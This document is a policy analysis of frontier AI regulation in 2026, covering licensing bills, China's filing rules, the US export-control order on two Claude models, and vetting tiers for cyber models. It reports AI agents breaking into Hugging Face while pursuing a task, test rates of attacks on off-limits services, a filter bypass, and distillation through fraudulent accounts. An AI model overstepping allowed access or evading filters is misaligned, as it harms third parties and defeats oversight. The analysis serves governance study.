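Within a few months, federal proposals also moved away from overriding state AI laws. FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, and a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have overridden state AI laws too. None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the SAFE AI Act's outline in November, quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor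 – not a ceiling".

### China's filing system

China already requires something close to a release licence, but the requirement doesn't depend on capability. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules don't cover research or internal tools that the public can't use. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services.

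The examination is largely about content. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political ones. A service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

In China, the state checks a service's output filter as part of deciding whether to license it. This complicates the case for licensing as an alternative to content control, because a government that can withhold a licence can make moderation a condition of granting one. The American bills have so far avoided this by tying refusal to catastrophic harm or safety standards.

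### Feasibility and the regulator's capacity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a general case against licensing in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing can't be enforced for long, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling and more people can afford to build one without permission. They also thought licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that many products would share the same flaws. They preferred to strengthen the likely targets of attacks.

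Supporters can reply that licences apply to the newest models, which remain very expensive, and that even a delay is useful. If vetted defenders get a hacking model some months before everyone else, they can use those months to repair flaws. Toh and Jain claim no more than this. They concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, and they expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive without ending it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that no licence can keep an ability scarce permanently, but a scheme meant only to delay its spread doesn't have to.

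Guha and colleagues raised a more practical problem in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). They argued that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing each demand technical knowledge and institutional capacity that governments may lack. The drafting of FRONTIER supports their argument. The July text gives a new Commerce official 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the official's office no budget or hiring authority and almost no power to charge fees. The essay suggests making more use of CAISI, which already exists.

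Private verifiers are one answer to the shortage of government experts. The Washington Examiner article favours them because the science of testing still has to be invented, and rebuilt as models change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), however, suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry created from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers to examine. It also warns that a release gate is binding only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. One well-funded agency could handle five companies, so the capacity problem looks solvable if Congress pays for it.

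### Regulatory capture

Established companies can meet licence requirements more easily than new competitors because they already have lawyers, safety staff and political connections. That gives them a reason to ask for licensing, and OpenAI did ask for it in 2023. The usual response to this concern is to exempt small firms. FRONTIER's heaviest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion, so start-ups are spared and most of the cost falls on the firms that critics suspect of wanting the law.

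Large developers may also try to weaken the rules that apply to them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. A month later Amodei called for the government to have the power to block training. Whatever the reason for the change, a legislator who had relied on the company's October draft would have ended up with much weaker rules than Amodei later called for.

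Verifiers are also at risk of capture. Under FRONTIER's July text, each large developer hires the organisation that assesses it, much as companies hire their financial auditors, so a strict verifier may lose a client. The bill's sponsors evidently saw this risk, since the text requires an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. Government evaluators, which the SAFE AI Act would use, don't depend on developers for fees, though some may hope to work for one later.

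### Free speech

In the United States, requiring official permission to publish something is a prior restraint, which courts are hostile to. Whether a model counts as speech is unsettled. The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged an export-licence requirement for an encryption program. The trial court treated source code, which people can read, as speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding.

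Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use the model to produce, but not its weights. The comparison of weights with object code is reasonable, because nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks. But they expect courts to accept a licensing scheme as an "administrative prior restraint", which can be lawful with enough procedural safeguards. Both work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and consider it in the public interest to restrict dangerous models, so a developer's lawyers would no doubt be less confident that courts would accept licensing.

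The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review by a court. FRONTIER's emergency orders have much the same safeguards. They expire, the Secretary must justify them at a hearing, and they can be challenged in federal court. A law like MONITOR, which keeps a model off the market until someone approves it, would need a firm deadline for the decision.

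Whether a licence refusal would survive in court also depends on its grounds. An agency that refuses a licence because a model can break into hospital networks is regulating what the model does. If it refused because it disapproved of the model's answers about politics, as a Chinese examiner may, it would be censoring speech, and an American court would almost certainly strike the refusal down. Mark and Scher are much less hopeful about classifying AI research as secret. A court would presume such classification unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

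## The 2026 US licence order on two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to require a licence for access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used that law to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer in any country, including the United States, could use either model.

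### From the executive order to the withdrawal

President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review of AI models on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares it with a May draft, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The order also gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. These tests would determine which models the review covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

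Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, before the agencies' deadline for setting that threshold. It had already tested Fable 5 with the government. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company as saying officials had approved the release.

Three days later, at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic disabled both models that night.

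On 26 June a second letter lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

### How a rule about nationality shut out everyone

The letter restricted access by place and by nationality. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule applied both to someone in Mumbai and to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle. It also applied to some of Anthropic's employees.

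A developer can often guess a user's country from their internet address, but the address doesn't reveal their citizenship. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and a source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act. Business customers made the problem harder, because a single company account may serve staff of a dozen nationalities, and some customers build products on Claude for users whom Anthropic never deals with.

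Ordinary vetting would not have solved this. Anthropic knew which organisations in Project Glasswing were using Mythos 5, but it still had to cut them all off. Checking that a company is real and does security work doesn't establish each employee's citizenship. Identity data helps a developer comply with a rule only if it includes the facts the rule depends on.

The second letter avoided the problem by naming organisations and covering their foreign employees, so Anthropic could restore access by checking accounts against a list. A dispute shortly before the order had been even simpler to resolve, because officials could name the customer that worried them and nobody else lost access. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House asked Anthropic to withdraw Mythos access from SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, and Anthropic did so immediately. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At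 the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, which quotes Wired, attributes the request to concern about the company's alleged ties to China.

The shutdown also alarmed American allies. A British MP, Al Carns, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Politicians in France and Britain saw the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI companies.

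### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the order followed a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found it. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the administration reluctantly imposed controls when Amodei refused. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

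Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It describes the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate, while Nolan's source said that nobody had previously told Anthropic of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the calls were about a faulty filter and officials mentioned national security only in the letter.

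Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. In its later tests, weaker models could do the same things, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so that finding would be awkward for the government, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

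The government may have known more than it disclosed. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. The public record isn't good enough to show whether the officials were right. If they were, the order may have stopped an intelligence operation; otherwise, it mainly deprived defenders of a useful tool.

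Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of export controls. He defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job.

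### Whether using a model is an export

BIS can impose a new export control by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports, with immediate effect. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, but it had never before used one to restrict every foreigner in the world.

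The letter cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

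Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second provision some factual basis. But that provision concerns the spies of a few countries, which makes it a strange justification for a rule that also covers, for example, a Canadian accountant.

Even if both provisions apply, they let Commerce control only exports and similar transfers. The government therefore has to show that a model is a controlled item, and that a user who types a question and reads the answer has received the model.

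Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the best candidate for a controlled item. But ordinary users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them, possibly including some of the people needed to repair the filters.

A second candidate is the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter imposed the requirement on the models and did not mention individual outputs.

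Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. This is why the letter could mention foreigners in the United States. But the rule requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 sees the model's replies but not its weights or source code. BIS also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the bureau's website.

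The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, since enough answers eventually reveal much of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities through distillation.

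When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, Congress was still considering a bill that would fill the gap. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using advanced chips through cloud services, but the bill's wording is much broader. According to a summary on Congress Docket, it would cover a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from anywhere other than the item's physical location. Most foreign users of a hosted model get access this way, though the government would still have to show that the model is an item under US jurisdiction.

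Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, so the bill doesn't prove this. But together with BIS's own opinions, the bill makes the critics' argument about ordinary users stronger than the government's. The government's position is stronger on employees who handle the weights.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before the court had ruled on that question.

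### The missing standard

An order to restrict a model needs some test of when it is too dangerous. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) sets out two possible tests. The government could ask whether a model gives an adversary anything that other tools don't already offer. Or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models are available.

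Fable 5 passes the first test if it is judged by what the bypass exposed, because weaker models could do the same. The government has a better case under the second test, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and an official could reasonably take one small flaw as a warning of larger ones. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. Commerce had not published this capability level, so other developers could not tell whether their models were above it.

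Hoefer argues for acting early because nobody can "un-export a capability" once it has spread. This argument is weaker for a hosted model like Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off within hours, although the company could not take back anything users had already learned from it.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce on 18 June for its criteria. Their twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), included whether other public models had the same ability, what would lead the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. They asked for answers by 26 June. Commerce's letter to Anthropic that day stated that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how the company had addressed the original concerns. Lutnick also kept the right to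 change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

The final letter relied on three promises by Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists them: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The letter allows Commerce to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change, but it doesn't define either condition.

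The most concrete change was the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The government had used a licence requirement, a form of access control, to get a stricter content filter.

### Speed and appeal

Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the concerns on a Thursday, and the models were offline by the end of Friday, which would be an impressively fast response to a real emergency.

Commerce saved time partly by acting without a review by other departments. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. His comparison with licence applications doesn't answer the House members' question, which was about a separate requirement in the 2018 act for consultation and public notice when identifying emerging technologies.

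Reversing the decision took much longer. Anthropic could apply for licences, but in practice it negotiated, sending technical staff to Washington and speaking regularly with Lutnick. A small developer might not have been able to negotiate this way. Spencer Fane notes that the final letter provides no notice, hearing or appeal if Commerce reimposes the controls, and that customers had no say at any stage.

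Anthropic complained that the order was not part of a transparent, fair process set out in law, though it doesn't object to the government having the power to block releases. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, similarly criticised making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

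The government's bad relations with Anthropic make it harder to draw general lessons from the June order. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". It is the only order of its kind, so it cannot be compared with one against a company on better terms with the White House. It was also an improvised use of export law, so it cannot show how well a licensing statute with deadlines and hearings would work.

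### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest comparison, although the government never issued an order against it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. The preview began the next day with around 20 companies.

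OpenAI's own tests put the model below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity that Astra later reached. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. But the company accepted the process as the quickest way to a broad release. After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

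A White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. But when asked at the July hearing how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the review process in the June order.

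The staged release was much less disruptive than the recall of Fable 5 because nobody depended on GPT-5.6 yet. But it left less room for a legal challenge. Legion LegalTech had a formal order to contest, while a company excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview faced only OpenAI's decision to comply with a request.

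## Identity checks, declared purposes and usage logs

OpenAI and Anthropic were vetting customers before the US government intervened in June 2026. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April. Both have since published detailed entry conditions. Applicants have to prove who they are, state what they want the model for and usually let the company keep a record of their use.

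### How the programmes grew

OpenAI first used Trusted Access for Cyber to reduce refusals on its ordinary models, then added specialist models. By May the program had three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the responses to the same requests at each level. In one example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks for a test against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses this even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack.

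Nothing in that last request establishes that the user has permission to attack the website, so OpenAI relies on having vetted them.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and in November it released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth specialist model of the year. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that the model has the same "Critical" rating as GPT-6 Astra and went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September.

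Anthropic first gave access to its strongest model to a group it had chosen itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the first 50 or so participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. The 150 that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which then offered only one level of access, to weaker models. In October Anthropic reorganised that programme into three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models.

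Biologists now have a programme of their own. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs them to the Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Entry conditions in late 2026

The table compares the tiers as OpenAI and Anthropic describe them.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, but not on GPT-6 Astra | Identity or business check; hardware security key for individuals |
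| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including GPT-6 Astra | Separate approval; login through the company's own sign-on system |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Some Daybreak Red organisations | OpenAI's newest specialist model | Further approval; API requests from approved networks only |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check; a second login factor |
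| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of offensive security work; background checks; company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Review in collaboration with the US government; proof of authority to test such systems |

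Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence it can verify with a third party. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. A company's in-house team must describe its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

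OpenAI may have an outside firm, Persona, verify that a business is genuine, and then checks the business's suitability itself. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells companies that want Daybreak Red to contact their account representative.

Approval does not give everyone at a company the wider access. OpenAI keeps the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them for chosen users or projects. Anthropic limits how many users a company can have in its two higher tiers, and a company that exceeds its limit loses the access in every workspace until it removes someone.

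### Receiving a result without using the model

A company that only wants its software repaired doesn't need direct access to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. The customer picks the code, the model searches it, and the product returns a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve each fix. Customers cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit, because the product gives them no way to prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower if users can receive only a patch or an alert.

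Security firms can sell similar products, or a service in which their own staff operate the model and hand over finished work. OpenAI offers its partners the same two arrangements. Anthropic approves each product or service separately and does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

This seems to be the best answer so far for organisations that have no security team and would struggle to pass a strict check, but it still has gaps. A thief who had stolen a company's source code could submit it and receive a list of its flaws. An attacker can also compare the patched code with the old version to find the flaw, then attack machines that have not been updated. Penetration testers get little from a product that cannot attack anything.

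### What each check establishes

An identity check links an account to a person. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie to compare with it. The check gives investigators someone to look for, but it doesn't establish that the person is honest or that the same person will be using the account later.

An affiliation check links the account to an organisation through its legal name, registration number and email domain. It catches invented companies, but registering a real one is cheap in many countries. This is probably why Anthropic wants a track record before it grants Red Team Access. For an organisation's account, Anthropic asks for details of the organisation and the person applying, so it relies on the organisation to vouch for the other users.

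Intent is much harder to verify. Both companies ask applicants to describe their work, and OpenAI makes the description part of a contract. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires the customer to guarantee that its answers are true and to report any material change. A false answer is a serious breach, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims over use that broke the rules, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms would worry an established company with money and a reputation to lose, but not a criminal using a shell company they planned to abandon.

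The usage declaration also gives whoever reads the logs something to compare them with. For example, requests to bypass a login look normal from a firm that declared penetration testing but strange from one that declared malware analysis.

Finally, the developer needs to know that the approved customer still controls the account. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that proves it holds a secret without revealing it. The proof works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Programs often log in with an API key instead, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. In Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept none. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys.

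The next table sets these checks, and the usage logs, against four ways of getting round them.

| Check | Stolen or borrowed login | Resold access | Dishonest employee | False declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID | Little help after sign-up | Identifies the seller, if an individual | Identifies only the person who applied | Little help |
| Company checks | Little help | Identifies the company | Little help | Catches invented companies |
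| Usage declaration | Little help | Makes resale a breach of contract | Defines what work is allowed | Allows a penalty after discovery |
| Hardware keys, approved networks | Strong protection | Weak if the seller relays requests | No help | No help |
| Usage logs | May show a change in behaviour | May show many people behind one account | May show work outside the declared purpose | May contradict the declaration |

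Resale defeats the login checks because the seller is a genuine customer, who logs in from an approved device, passes on a buyer's requests and sends back the answers. Dishonest employees are a similar problem. Anthropic's higher tiers require background checks on users, but the users' own organisation attests that it has done them. The limits of 75 and 25 users at least reduce how many people could abuse the access.

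Checks on users can't stop a model from going further than its user intended. Riley describes an incident in July 2026 when agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task the company had given them. OpenAI then built a test with a difficult assignment and easily hacked services nearby that were off limits to the model. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not do so in any run. OpenAI had to solve this problem by training the model rather than by vetting users more thoroughly.

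### Rejecting honest applicants

Vetting errors fall mostly on honest people, as in the example of the essay detector. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people apply for access and 50 are malicious. A check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest:

- It stops 45 malicious applicants and admits 5.
- It turns away 2% of 99,950 honest applicants, which is 1,999 people.

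The check turns away 44 honest applicants for every malicious one it stops, so about 98% of the people it rejects are honest. That may still be justified if each malicious applicant it stops could have shut down a hospital. It would be hard to justify for a tool that only explained how malware works, which is a good reason to have several tiers with different checks.

Letting people try again helps honest applicants more than malicious ones, at least at first. Anthropic allows a rejected applicant to reapply after seven days. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would admit all but about 40 of the 1,999 honest people, along with 4 or 5 more of the malicious ones. But after ten attempts each, about 33 of the 50 malicious applicants would get in (1 − 0.9^10 is about 65%). In practice, a developer can compare a new application with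 the old one, so the attempts are independent only if the applicant returns with a convincing new identity.

The share of malicious applicants is hard to measure because the ones who get through look like everyone else. A developer can't easily calculate what it gained by rejecting people, even though it can count the rejections.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release through Project Glasswing, and had used it regularly since. Fortune (2026) wrote that they got in partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

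Checking Glasswing's members more carefully would not have prevented this, because the access came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Anthropic's October rules require a company that relies on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for its own access. That reduces borrowed access among customers, but a developer also has to control its own contractors' access.

The case also shows a weakness in monitoring. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, so a system that searches logs for attacks would have found little, even though unauthorized people were using the model. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of the access, which suggests the company learned of it from outside rather than from its logs.

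### Fraudulent accounts and resellers

The best-documented evasion of account checks involved ordinary customer accounts, which get much less scrutiny than the security tiers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

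Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. A reseller runs a large network of accounts and spreads its customers' requests among them. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller replaces it. One network included more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

Each fraudulent account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. The individual requests looked harmless too. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

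Anthropic linked the accounts through their usage records. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

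This case is good evidence that usage logs work, but not that sign-up checks do. Anthropic identified the companies, but only after they had collected millions of answers. It also named educational accounts, start-up programmes and security research programmes as the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Each favours a group that Anthropic wants to help, so people have a reason to pretend they belong to it. A vetted tier gives them a much stronger reason to lie, and its stricter checks have to make up for that.

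### Retention and zero-retention contracts

Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default. Ansari found that OpenAI also keeps its standard abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. Google keeps its standard logs for 90 days and logs for certain high-risk models for 60. If a hospital discovers a break-in three months after it happened, a developer that keeps logs for 30 days will have deleted the attacker's requests unless it had already flagged and saved them.

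Many businesses don't want their records kept for even 30 days. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer deletes each request and answer after processing it. A law firm or a bank may insist on this because nobody can steal or demand records that no longer exist. But the developer can then check each request only by itself, and may miss an attack spread across several requests.

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on retaining customer data. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, but it considered the rule essential. Later that month, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026),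 OpenAI promised eligible business customers that they could keep zero retention. It said it would add a system called Private Safety Processing to look for misuse across interactions without giving its staff access to the content.

Both companies have since moved towards a compromise. OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing for zero-retention projects that use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers will store the data on infrastructure they control and automated monitoring will check it there. This keeps the records from Anthropic but leaves them with the organisation whose staff they may incriminate, so the design will need to stop a dishonest administrator from deleting them.

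Anthropic's system was not yet available in early December. Until it is, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program that already had zero retention can keep it when they use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity. For these customers, Anthropic has suspended a safeguard it called essential. They may well be its most trusted customers, but an employee of a trusted organisation could still misuse the model.

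The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero-retention contracts, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Consumer accounts never had zero retention.

### Privacy

Logs of security work can themselves be dangerous. If a power company asks a model to check its control systems, the log may list flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Thirty days of such requests from many companies would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Keeping logs therefore makes it easier for the developer to catch attackers among its customers, but also gives outsiders a reason to break into its systems.

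Identity checks create another collection of sensitive data, including passport and face images. Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher investigating spyware used by their own government. A vetting programme cannot give that researcher access without knowing who they are.

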